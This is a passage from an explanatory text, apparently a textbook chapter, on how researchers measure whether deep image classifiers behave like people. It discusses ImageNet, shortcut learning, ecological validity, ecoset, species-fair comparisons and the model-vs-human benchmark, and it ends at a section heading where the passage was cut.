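# Human-like behaviour in deep networks: what it means and how it is measured

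## Human-level accuracy and human-like behaviour

A deep neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep networks now match or beat people's scores on many tasks, and recognising objects in photographs was among the first. Matching scores do not show whether a network behaves like a person, because the two can reach the same score while making different mistakes. Suppose a person and a network each label the same 100 photographs and each get 90 right. They may both miss the same ten, or each may miss a different ten, in which case one is right and the other wrong on twenty photographs.

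A network is *human-level* on a task if it scores as well as people do, regardless of which answers it gets right or wrong. It is *human-like* if it responds as people do, including making the same errors and hesitating in the same places. A network can be human-like in this sense whether or not its internal processes resemble those of people.

### Classifiers, test sets and trials

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a number for every label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest number. Developers collect labelled pictures and split them at random into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to set the network's connection strengths, then use the test set, which plays no part in training, to check whether the classifier also works on similar pictures. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed test set that the classifier labels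 correctly.

Much of the evidence about networks and people goes back to ImageNet, a collection of photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 categories and did not release the correct labels for the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error on this "top-5" measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, achieved by the network AlexNet, and to 2.25% by 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest.

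The human error rate in these comparisons, 5.1%, comes from one trained annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues also tested a second annotator, who got 12.0% wrong. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported what its authors believed to be the first result better than 5.1%. According to that paper, the better annotator had practised on labelled images and used a special interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. People's errors came mainly from fine distinctions (the list has 120 kinds of dog) and from not knowing that a category was on the list. Human-level accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends partly on knowing the thousand category names. The 2015 paper also cautions that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

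Vision researchers still report ImageNet accuracy more often than any other measure, usually in a stricter "top-1" form that counts only the first guess. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the part used for scoring. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from several categories although the benchmark accepted only one answer. With the new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The score of EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more for models that depend less on supervised training. Networks that depend more on it had presumably learned the conventions and mistakes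 of the old labels, which would account for some of their benchmark accuracy.

Laboratory experiments measure behaviour in trials, each consisting of one picture and one answer. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people and networks on such trials. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. A network trained on ImageNet has labels for dog breeds but not for "dog", so the researchers averaged its probabilities over all the breeds, and did the same for the other categories. Random guessing would be right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. On plain ImageNet photographs, people and networks both got about 96% right, which leaves few errors to compare, so researchers who want to see differences use altered pictures.

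When a set of pictures is split at random into training and test pictures, both come from the same statistical distribution, and the test is *in-distribution*. Pictures that come from a different source, or have alterations that the training set lacks, are *out-of-distribution*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why the distinction matters with a toy problem, in which a small network learned to label pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A network can solve the in-distribution test using shape, position or the number of white pixels,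 so its score on that test can't show which of the three it used.

Some networks recognize cows in photos taken on grass but not in photos taken on a beach. If every cow in the training set stood in a meadow, a photo of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution for the network. For a person who has seen many cows and beaches, it is at most a little odd. Whether an image is out-of-distribution therefore depends on whose experience is used as the reference.

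### Scoring, answering and working like a person

Three claims about networks are often made together: that a network scores as well as people, that it answers as people do, and that it works internally as people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level accuracy from similarity to people in errors, uncertainty and the spread of answers across a population. They treat inner workings as a separate question.

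The person and the network can each get 90 of the hundred photographs right and still give different answers. *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* (Momennejad, 2022) gives a real example from chess, where superhuman programs do not produce human-like sequences of moves. When the answers differ, the equal score also depends on which photographs are tested. Suppose the person and the network missed different photographs. On only the ten that the network missed, the person would score 100% and the network 0%, and on the ten that the person missed, the scores would be reversed. If both had missed the same ten, their scores would be equal on any selection from the hundred.

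*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a thought experiment of this kind for real networks. One test set would contain photographs from slightly unusual angles and adversarial images, which have tiny changes computed to flip a network's answer. People would do about as well as before, but networks could fall to 0%. A second set would contain distorted images, without adversarial changes, on which people do badly and networks do well. Both sets seem feasible to build, which Wichmann and Geirhos take as evidence that people and networks do not recognise images in similar ways.

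Human-like behaviour guarantees human-level accuracy only when a system gives the same answer as people on every item. As Ying and colleagues point out, a system may err and hesitate in human ways and still be less accurate than people overall.

Inferring inner workings from behaviour is harder. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two methods for sorting a list. Quicksort divides the list around a chosen value and then sorts each part, while Mergesort sorts the two halves and then merges them. Both always produce the same output, so the output can't show which one is running. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* adds that brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people could each carry out the same sorting method. With five methods and four kinds of machinery, there are already twenty possible explanations of one behaviour.

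Success at a task is also a poor guide to the mechanism behind it. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback signals from later stages of processing to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary.

If two observers use the same strategy, they should tend to fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. They measure the similarity with error consistency, a score of agreement beyond what chance would produce. Behaviour can thus count against the claim that a network works like a person, but it can't establish that claim. Two people don't make identical errors either, so a network's difference from people means little until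 one knows how much people differ from one another.

Internal resemblance to the brain, at least as researchers currently measure it, does not guarantee human-like behaviour either. Momennejad recounts that researchers were enthusiastic when the upper layers of convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet, predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in object recognition. But the same networks misclassified images when researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

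### Tools, models and the verdict of 2023

Whether such failures matter depends on what a network is for. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between tools and models. A tool helps with research but is not itself of scientific interest. A psychologist can use linear regression to analyse reaction times without claiming that the participants' minds perform regression. Networks are excellent tools. DeepLabCut, for example, tracks the posture of animals in video without markers on their bodies. A model is a concrete instance of a theory, so it has to resemble the phenomenon. Wichmann and Geirhos suspect that the success of networks as tools has led researchers to treat them as theories of vision.

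A statistical model uses general-purpose machinery to map inputs to the correct outputs. A mechanistic model is meant to capture the causal steps in between, using parts based on what the field already knows. In vision science, these might be filters tuned to coarse or fine detail and a mechanism that adjusts sensitivity to contrast. Wichmann and Geirhos class deep networks as statistical models at best, because researchers cannot yet say what the many thousands of units in a network contribute to a given decision.

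A network can meet this standard without working like a visual system, but the standard is strict about behaviour. They argue that even a statistical model has to fail on the images where people fail, and that matching people's overall accuracy is not enough.

Wichmann and Geirhos apply the standard to *core object recognition*, the fast and seemingly effortless sorting of things into everyday categories such as cat, car or house. It does not include recognising a particular cat or judging distance. Networks do best at this task, so the comparison favours them if anything. In May 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of human behaviour on it, because networks coped badly with unusual viewpoints and some distortions, made different errors from people and relied less on shape. Adversarial changes that do not mislead people could also change the networks'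 answers.

Wichmann and Geirhos called any assessment like theirs "a snapshot in time". They saw no theoretical barrier to adequate networks and expected further progress. Much of their evidence comes from 52 networks that Geirhos and others had tested in 2021. It is strong evidence about that generation of networks, but newer systems need to be tested separately.

### Who asks, and why

Engineers care whether a network makes human-like errors because people who work with it have to foresee where it will fail. Geirhos and colleagues, in their paper on shortcuts, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Nobody would anticipate this failure from knowing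 which scans doctors find hard. A supervisor can guess which answers to check if a network misses the same ten photographs that people miss, but not if it misses ten that look easy, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

Ying and colleagues argue that people can predict and coordinate with a partner whose reasoning resembles their own, but that copying human errors may do harm in theorem proving or protein structure prediction. For judgements of humour or moral permissibility, which have no normative standard of correctness, they consider it necessary to compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers.

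Psychologists want a network to serve as a model of the person. Their traditional models of thinking usually have fewer than 20 adjustable parameters and take in a few features chosen by the researcher. Networks can start from raw photographs and handle far more complex tasks, but critics say they replace one black box with another. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, think networks are worth using despite this, provided that psychologists stop borrowing their tests from machine learning, and they propose treating the network as a laboratory participant.

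Earlier experience has shaped the abilities of human participants, so the network should first be trained on tasks like those that shaped them. It then takes the same diagnostic task as the people. The researcher chooses test pictures in the range where human performance is most sensitive to change, rather than at random from a large collection, and varies one property, such as contrast or noise, in steps. The network should get little additional training on the laboratory task, because with enough of it almost any network would fit the task perfectly, and the result would not show what the network had learned beforehand.

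The comparison then covers more than accuracy. Ma and Peters write $p(r \mid s)$ for the probability of response $r$ to stimulus $s$, and in its fullest form their criterion is

$$p_{\text{human}}(r \mid s) \approx p_{\text{DNN}}(r \mid s)$$

for every stimulus, where DNN stands for the deep network. Say that a blurred animal draws the answer "cat" on 70% of trials with people and "dog" on 30%. A network that answers "cat" every time gives the majority answer and still fails the criterion, because the hesitation is missing. One standard measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_r p_{\text{human}} \ln (p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{DNN}})$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and about 0.15 for a network that splits 90 to 10. Ma and Peters warn that it is often hard to estimate and that it gives the size of a difference without its nature. For the nature they recommend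 the psychologist's usual instruments, among them tables of which category observers mistake for which, reaction times and learning curves.

A network with a superhuman score can still be part of this programme. Psychologists have long worked with ideal observers, models that make the best possible use of the available information and so outperform people. These models behave more like people when researchers add limits such as sensory noise or a small memory. Ma and Peters expect that researchers could modify a superhuman network in a similar way.

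The human side of the comparison needs as much scrutiny as the network's. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for judging other minds and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. One instance is the criticism that networks need thousands of examples to learn a category that people learn from one. Buckner counts an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one, because he includes the changing views of the toy and their later replay in memory.

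## Ecologically valid tasks and fair comparisons

Ma and Peters want networks to train on tasks like those that shaped people's abilities. Psychologists call such tasks ecologically valid, although Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, meant something else by it.

### Two meanings of ecological validity

Brunswik defined ecological validity as the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as a pattern of light on the retina, and a property of an object in the world. Holleman and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the term to this definition and point out how far current usage has moved from it.

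*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* illustrates the definition with the example of someone guessing a stranger's age. The observer can't perceive age directly and must infer it from cues such as grey hair. Brunswik's "lens model" contains three correlations. Ecological validity relates the cue to the true age, *cue utilization* relates the cue to the observer's guess, and *achievement* relates the guess to the true age. Ecological validity and cue utilization can differ because an observer may rely heavily on a cue that predicts age poorly.

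The same correlations describe a network that has learned a shortcut. Take 100 photographs, 50 with a cow and 50 without, and suppose that grass appears in 45 of the cow photographs and 5 of the others. The correlation between grass and cows is

$$r = \frac{45 \cdot 45 - 5 \cdot 5}{50 \cdot 50} = 0.8$$

A network that answers "cow" whenever there is grass has a cue utilization of 1 and an achievement of 0.8, and it gets 90 photographs right. On 100 photographs from a coast where grass appears in half of the cow scenes and half of the others, the correlation between grass and cows drops to 0 and the same network gets 50 right. Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense is a property of the environment, so it can change whenever the pictures come from somewhere else.

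Brunswik used a separate term, *representative design*, for making experiments resemble life, and developed the idea in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). According to *Keep it real*, he complained that psychologists sample their participants so that the results will generalise to a population, but pick their stimuli and tasks by hand. He wanted researchers to sample situations too, preserving the frequencies and correlations those situations have in life.

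The usual alternative is *systematic design*, in which the researcher varies a few variables and holds the others constant. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* gives a medical example of the risk. Older people are more likely to have certain diseases. If a researcher writes case descriptions in which age varies independently of everything else, that link disappears, and participants may make different decisions than they would about real cases.

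Most authors now say "ecological validity" when they mean something close to representative design. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* quotes a textbook definition under which a study has high ecological validity if its conditions resemble the natural setting where the results will apply. Other researchers had discussed a driving simulator's ecological validity in terms of how well it reproduced driving on real roads, and Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007) replied that this usage confused Brunswik's two concepts.

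*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* goes further and calls the popular concept ill-formed and unspecific. The criticism has some merit, because "similar to life" doesn't specify which similarities matter. The soundscape paper gives three criteria: the participants should represent the population of interest, the conditions should represent the real ones, and the task should call on similar mental processes. An experiment can do well on one of these and badly on another.

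The simplest choice is to follow current usage and define ecological validity as the degree to which a task and its materials resemble what people meet outside the laboratory. Brunswik's correlation can then be called *cue validity*, much as in the title of Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*.

Representative pictures make it harder to find out how a network reaches its answers. In the first set of cow photographs, a network that relies on grass and one that relies on the animal's shape disagree on only 10 out of 100 pictures. To tell them apart efficiently, a researcher has to show many cows without grass and many grassy scenes without cows, which breaks the natural correlation between cows and grass. A representative sample is the right choice for estimating how well a network will do in a given environment, but finding out which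 cues it uses usually takes less natural pictures.

### Ecoset

ImageNet is not a representative sample of what people see. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) note that the ImageNet contest categories include many breeds of dog but no category for human beings. They built an alternative called ecoset, which has more than 1.5 million images in 565 categories, chosen by how often people talk about a thing and how concrete it is.

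The frequencies came from a collection of 51 million words of American film and television subtitles. The concreteness scores came from an existing survey in which people had rated 40,000 words on a five-point scale. "Strawberry" is near the concrete end of the scale and "hope" near the abstract end. Mehrer and colleagues kept only nouns rated 4 or higher and ranked them by a frequency-concreteness index:

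$$\text{FCI} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{word frequency}}{\max(\text{word frequency})} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{concreteness}}{\max(\text{concreteness})}$$

A noun with a tenth of the maximum frequency and the maximum concreteness would score $0.5 \cdot 0.1 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.55$.

The researchers then went through the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns by hand. They kept *basic-level* categories, the everyday middle level of naming, such as "dog" rather than "terrier" or "animal". They merged synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" and dropped parts of objects, such as "wheel" and "hand". Each remaining category needed at least 700 available images. About 94% of the final images came from the large ImageNet database, which was also the source of the contest set. However, only 12.7% of ecoset's images appear in the contest set, and only 24% of its categories have a direct match there.

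To measure the effect of the new categories, Mehrer and colleagues trained two network designs on each image set. One was a version of AlexNet. The other, vNet, has ten layers whose units respond to progressively larger parts of the image, to imitate successive areas of the human visual system. They trained ten copies of each design on each set, each starting from different random connection strengths, because copies of the same design can turn out differently.

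For the behavioural test, people had judged similarity by arranging pictures of 92 objects on a flat surface, with similar objects close together. For every pair of objects, the researchers compared the distance in people's arrangements with the difference between the network's internal responses to the two pictures. They did not adjust the networks to fit the human data. They expressed the match as a share of the explainable variance, which they estimated from how well the other participants' average predicted each individual. In the final layer, ecoset training raised this share by 6.8 percentage points for AlexNet and 5.7 for vNet. The share reached about 60% in the best-matching layers.

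Training on ecoset also improved the match with brain scans. In scans of five people who viewed 1,200 natural scenes, AlexNet's final layers explained up to 13 percentage points more of the explainable variance in higher visual cortex, and vNet's explained up to 17 points more. In scans of 15 people who viewed the 92 objects, the gains were up to 12 points for AlexNet and up to 9 for vNet.

Ecoset has fewer categories than the contest set and a different number of images in each, which might have explained the gains. Mehrer and colleagues therefore cut both sets to 565 categories with matching numbers of images and retrained vNet. Ecoset's advantage remained in the later layers, for both the brain data and the similarity judgements.

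That control leaves two explanations open. Ecoset's categories cover different things, and they require coarser distinctions, since a network no longer has to tell one breed of terrier from another. The gains in predicting brain activity were largest for people and animals, even though only 19% of ecoset's categories are animate, against 39% in the contest set. Mehrer and colleagues describe the gains as modest and suggest that both the choice of objects and the basic-level labels may have contributed. They left comparing the networks' classification errors with people's for later work, so the ecoset results are evidence about similarity judgements and internal responses, but provide little evidence about whether the networks fail on the same pictures as people.

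Ecoset is closer to daily life only in its categories. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that using American subtitles biases the selection of categories toward Western cultures. The images are photographs from the web, which differ from the stream of views that an infant or adult gets while moving around. Frequency in speech is also an imperfect guide to what people look at. For example, most people see their own hands all day, but the selection rules exclude "hand". Brunswik's representative design would require sampling the scenes people encounter in daily life.

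### Natural tasks and what they change

Ecological validity matters mainly if simplified tasks give different results from natural ones. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that they often do, both in how people behave and in what networks learn.

On one definition, an experiment is more naturalistic if it covers more of the natural variation over which a theory ought to hold. A researcher can widen something the experiment already varies, for example by adding more everyday objects to a classification task, or add something that was missing, such as testing judgements about spoken as well as written sentences. This definition is less vague than "similar to life" because the theory under test determines which kinds of variation matter.

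One of their examples about people is a 2017 study of moral choice by Francis and colleagues. Participants faced the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes at the cost of one life. When they read the story as text, 40% said they would pull a switch to divert the trolley toward the one person. In virtual reality, 55% pulled it. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge. Only 10% of those who read the text said they would push, but 65% did so in virtual reality.

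Carvalho and Lampinen attribute the change to a shift from moral judgement to moral action. Nobody is really harmed in virtual reality, so the 65% is not an estimate of what people would do on a real bridge. But the study does show that people have no single answer to the footbridge problem that a network could match. A model that chose to push in 10% of cases would resemble people who read the problem as text but differ greatly from people in the simulation.

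In a 2020 experiment, Hill and colleagues trained two models on the same language instructions and tested both on the same new ones. One model acted as an agent in a simulated environment, and the other only classified screenshots from it. The agent generalised perfectly to the new instructions, while the classifier did substantially worse. Three-dimensional surroundings and a first-person view also improved generalisation.

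Carvalho and Lampinen point out that when a model trained on simplified data does not generalise as people do, the cause may be the model or the data. A network trained only to match labels to still photographs has learned from a much narrower range of experience than a person has, and its errors may partly reflect that.

Carvalho and Lampinen's paper collects cases in which a natural setting changed the outcome, so we can't tell from it how often that happens. They would keep simple experiments, but they want the same model to predict people's behaviour in both the simple setting and increasingly natural ones, on examples new to both the model and the participants. This test is harder than either setting alone because a model can't pass it by fitting the peculiarities of one experiment.

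### Performance and competence

A natural task can still be unfair to one of the participants. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", though they know the correct form. Babies' poor control of their hands can hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if it did not exist, but they look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall.

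People and networks also work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a network receives the whole image at the same resolution. A person can describe a picture in any words, while a classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons "species-fair", and each had already changed the interpretation of a published difference between people and networks.

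One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the network a human limitation. Adversarial images often contain changes too small for people to see, so people may be unaffected by them because of the limits of the eye or the screen. Elsayed and colleagues put a simple model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that also looked dog-like to people. People who saw the changed picture briefly then tended to answer "dog".

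Researchers can also impose one of the network's limitations on people. Networks confidently give labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look like meaningless noise to people. Zhou and Firestone asked people to label these patterns by choosing from a few of the network's labels. People chose the network's answer more often than chance. A classifier cannot answer "black and white bars that look a bit like a crossword", so its strange label may just be the best one available.

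Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for each participant. Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until people could no longer name the object, and found that recognition dropped suddenly. If 90% of people recognise the smallest usable crop and 20% recognise the next one down, the "recognition gap" is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs, and the researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack.

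The programs had been tested on crops chosen for people, though. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's responses to choose the crops and found a gap of 0.99. The search guarantees some gap, because it stops only when the network's probability for the correct answer falls below 0.5 on every smaller crop, but not one this large. People and the network both suddenly stop recognising the object as the crops get smaller, but at different crops.

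In each case, the fairer test reduced a difference without removing it. People agreed with the networks' labels for noise patterns more often than chance, but far from always. People and networks also still need different crops.

Defenders of networks could blame every failure on performance constraints. Firestone answers that fair tests can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee's throat may be unsuited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. Nim still did not acquire the grammar of sign language, which made the difference from human children more convincing.

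Firestone's corresponding example for networks was judging whether two shapes are the same or different. In a study by Kim and colleagues, nine networks with at most six layers stayed at or near chance on this task, which people find trivial. Funke and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a deeper network already trained on ImageNet, reached high accuracy on the same family of problems with 28,000 training images, where Kim and colleagues had used a million. With only 1,000 images, it still did worse on same-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Funke and colleagues do not count this as a difference from people, because people come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience. The difference that Firestone took to be deep therefore depended at least partly on which networks Kim and colleagues tested.

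Human-like behaviour, unlike human-like knowledge, is a matter of performance. If a network and a person give different answers under the same conditions, their behaviour differs, even though the network might have the right underlying competence. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence matters here because it shows how hard it is to make the conditions the same, and how easily a difference between two tests can be mistaken for a difference between the network and the person.

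### A similarity that further tests overturned

Unequal conditions can make networks look less human than they are. Testing under too few conditions can make them look more human than they are, as Funke and colleagues found with a task about closed outlines. People are good at noticing whether a line closes into a shape, and psychologists think they do this partly by following the line as a whole. Networks seem to rely more on local details, so Funke and colleagues expected the task to be hard for them.

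Each picture contained a main line of three to nine straight segments, forming either a closed or an open shape, surrounded by shorter distracting lines, all black on a grey background. People saw two pictures in succession and correctly chose the one with the closed shape 88.39% of the time. After further training on such pictures, ResNet-50 classified 99.95% of new ones correctly. On its own, this result suggested that the network had learned what a closed shape is.

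Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It performed well on curved outlines, outlines made of more segments, and pictures without distracting lines. Larger outlines reduced its accuracy somewhat, and changing the thickness or colour of the lines reduced it almost to chance. People scored 90.52% with white lines, so the change of colour did not hurt their performance. The researchers did not test people on all 15 variations, but expected them to do well on every one.

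Local details might have let the network get almost every picture right without a general notion of closedness. To test this, Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33, a network that processes the picture only in patches of 33 by 33 pixels and cannot follow a line across the image. It still got close to 90% right. The distracting lines all had segments at least 32 pixels long, while the main line could have shorter ones, so a loose end on a short segment meant that the outline was open. In Brunswik's terms, this cue had high validity within the set of pictures. The designers had not noticed it, because people would not think of solving the task that way.

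ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the same detail. When the researchers changed the distracting lines so that many also had short segments, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well. What ResNet-50 used instead remains unknown. Funke and colleagues also concede that its failures do not prove that it lacks any notion of a closed shape, since performance can differ despite similar competence. The result is clearer for its behaviour, since its answers matched people's on one kind of picture but differed from them when the lines changed colour.

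### The model-vs-human benchmark as a worked case

Researchers who compare people and networks have to decide how natural to make the test and how to keep it fair, two goals that often conflict. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues illustrate these choices with the benchmark they built in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The benchmark, now known as model-vs-human, consists of 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 answers from 90 people.

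The observers sat in a dark chamber, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. A picture about 5.6 cm wide appeared in the centre for 200 milliseconds, and a pattern of visual noise replaced it. The observer then clicked on one of the 16 categories used in *Beyond accuracy*.

The categories are natural in one respect, since people ordinarily call a dog a dog and many could not name its breed. Choosing from a fixed list is less natural, but it gives people and networks the same options. The networks had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes, of which 227 belong to one of the 16 categories. To get a network's answer, Geirhos and colleagues again averaged its probabilities within each category:

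$$p(\text{category}) \propto \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{class}_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of classes in the category. Adding the probabilities without dividing by $n$ would favour large categories. Say that a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.004 and gives 0.3 to a category with a single class. The dogs add up to 0.4 and would win, although no single breed is at all likely. A network trained on a thousand equally common classes treats dogs as a hundred times more likely in advance than the single-class category, whereas the test shows all 16 categories equally often. Dividing by $n$ corrects for this.

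The appendix to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* explains why the researchers chose not to retrain each network's last layer on the 16 categories. Retraining involves many choices that could influence the results, and in one small network the last layer holds more than half of the adjustable connections.

The benchmark differs most from everyday seeing in its viewing time. People normally move their eyes over a scene and look for as long as they need. Most of the tested networks pass signals through their layers once, from input to output, while the brain also uses feedback, which takes time. Showing the picture briefly limits how much feedback can contribute. The noise mask limits it further by interfering with processing that continues after the picture has gone. Both put a machine-like limit on people, which is Firestone's second kind of fairness.

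Showing people each image for only a fifth of a second limits what the comparison can establish. Geirhos and colleagues report that the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The result applies to core object recognition and leaves open how a network compares with someone who can take a second look.

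The observers first did 320 practice trials on unaltered pictures, where a beep marked their mistakes. They got no such feedback on the altered pictures. This is roughly like training a network on ordinary photographs and then testing it on altered ones without further training.

Only four to ten people saw each kind of alteration, but most of them judged more than a thousand pictures. Geirhos and colleagues preferred this to a large online study because they could control the timing, screen contrast and viewing distance. Observers of the same alteration also saw the same pictures. An earlier study had shown different pictures to different people, which was enough to calculate average accuracy but not to find out whether two people fail on the same picture. The benchmark is weaker as a sample of humanity, because it had few observers and they all came to one university laboratory for payment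 or course credit.

Five of the 17 sets change the style of the picture. They contain sketches, outlines made by an edge filter, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and objects with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another. The other twelve apply alterations such as blur, noise, rotation, reduced contrast or false colours, most at several strengths. Unaltered photographs would be more natural, but they produce too few errors to compare.

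The benchmark also leaves out the easiest version of each graded alteration, and any version on which people average below 20% accuracy. Below that cutoff people are mostly guessing, so their errors carry little information. In the contrast test, pictures at 50, 30, 15, 10 and 5% contrast count toward the score, while those at 100, 3 and 1% do not. Because the cutoff depends only on human performance, the score leaves out a clear difference in behaviour if a network can still identify objects at 1% contrast, where people can't.

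People see some of these alterations in ordinary life, such as sketches and silhouettes in books, black-and-white photographs in old newspapers, and low contrast on foggy mornings. They have much less experience with photographs in false colours or with scrambled image structure. The researchers intended all 17 sets to be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. That is less certain for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP probably wasn't trained on many of the stranger distortions, but probably had more exposure to greyscale and low-contrast pictures. Two networks given the same test can therefore differ greatly in how much relevant training they have had. For the kinds of pictures people see in ordinary life, the network with more of that training may be the fairer match for a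 person.

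## Matching people across situations they regard as similar

If Funke and colleagues had tested ResNet-50 only on closed outlines drawn in black, they might have taken its behaviour for human-like. A stricter criterion guards against this mistake. It requires a human-like model to match a person's judgements on a familiar set of cases and on every other set that the person would treat as the same task.

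This is a working definition, not an established one. Ma and Peters asked for a match between the response probabilities of people and networks, and the definition adds where the match has to hold. Write $T_0$ for the familiar set and $\mathcal{S}$ for the collection of sets that people regard as similar to it, including $T_0$ itself. The criterion is then

$$p_{\text{human}}(r \mid s) \approx p_{\text{model}}(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every item } s \text{ in every set } T \in \mathcal{S}$$

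One set on which a model's answers differ from people's is enough to refute the claim that the model is human-like in this sense, but matching sets can only support the claim, because the model might still differ from people on an untested set that they also regard as similar. The claim has more support for a model that has matched people on sketches, fog and odd viewpoints than for one that has matched them only on ordinary photographs.

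### What "similar" could mean

The criterion depends on what "regard as similar" means. It could mean that people say two sets of items pose the same task, that they do equally well on both, or that they give the same answers on both. Comparing answers requires each item in one set to have a counterpart in the other, such as a photograph and its blurred copy. Four examples show how much these meanings differ.

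| | People say it is the same task | People do equally well | People give the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same categories | Presumably | Yes | No counterparts to compare |
| Sketches of the same categories | Probably | Nearly | Usually, for a sketch made from a photograph |
| The same photographs, heavily blurred | Perhaps, "but harder" | No | No |
| The same photographs, with changes too small to see | Yes | Yes | Yes |

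The entries on accuracy for sketches and blur use data that Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, took from the model-vs-human benchmark. At the strongest blur, people did no better than guessing. Their accuracy on sketches did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unaltered pictures, but this is weak evidence that the two are equal, because only about four people saw each kind of picture and the researchers used a strict 1% threshold. The corrected p-value for sketches was 0.016, which would be significant at the more common 5% threshold.

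All three meanings give the same result only for changes too small to see. Adversarial images count so clearly against a network because people take the changed picture for the original, so a network that switches its answer has departed from human behaviour under all three meanings.

Heavily blurred photographs are the hardest case. They fall outside the criterion if similar sets are those on which people do equally well, and a human-like model can then respond to them in any way. But they may fall inside it if similar sets are those that people would call the same task, and the model then has to fail on them as people do.

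Equal accuracy is a poor definition of similarity on its own. Someone may name the objects in 95% of photographs and solve 95% of simple sums correctly without regarding the two as the same task. Requiring equal accuracy or the same answers also excludes every set that people find harder, although human errors on those sets are some of the best evidence about how people see. It therefore seems best to include every set that people regard as the same task, and then compare all answers, including wrong answers.

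That choice has a practical drawback, because experiments usually measure accuracy and don't ask people whether two sets of images pose the same task. Researchers generally assume the task is the same if the instructions and list of categories are. This assumption is safe for new photographs of dogs and chairs, but less safe for a grey smear that an observer has to call either a dog or a chair.

### New photographs of the same things

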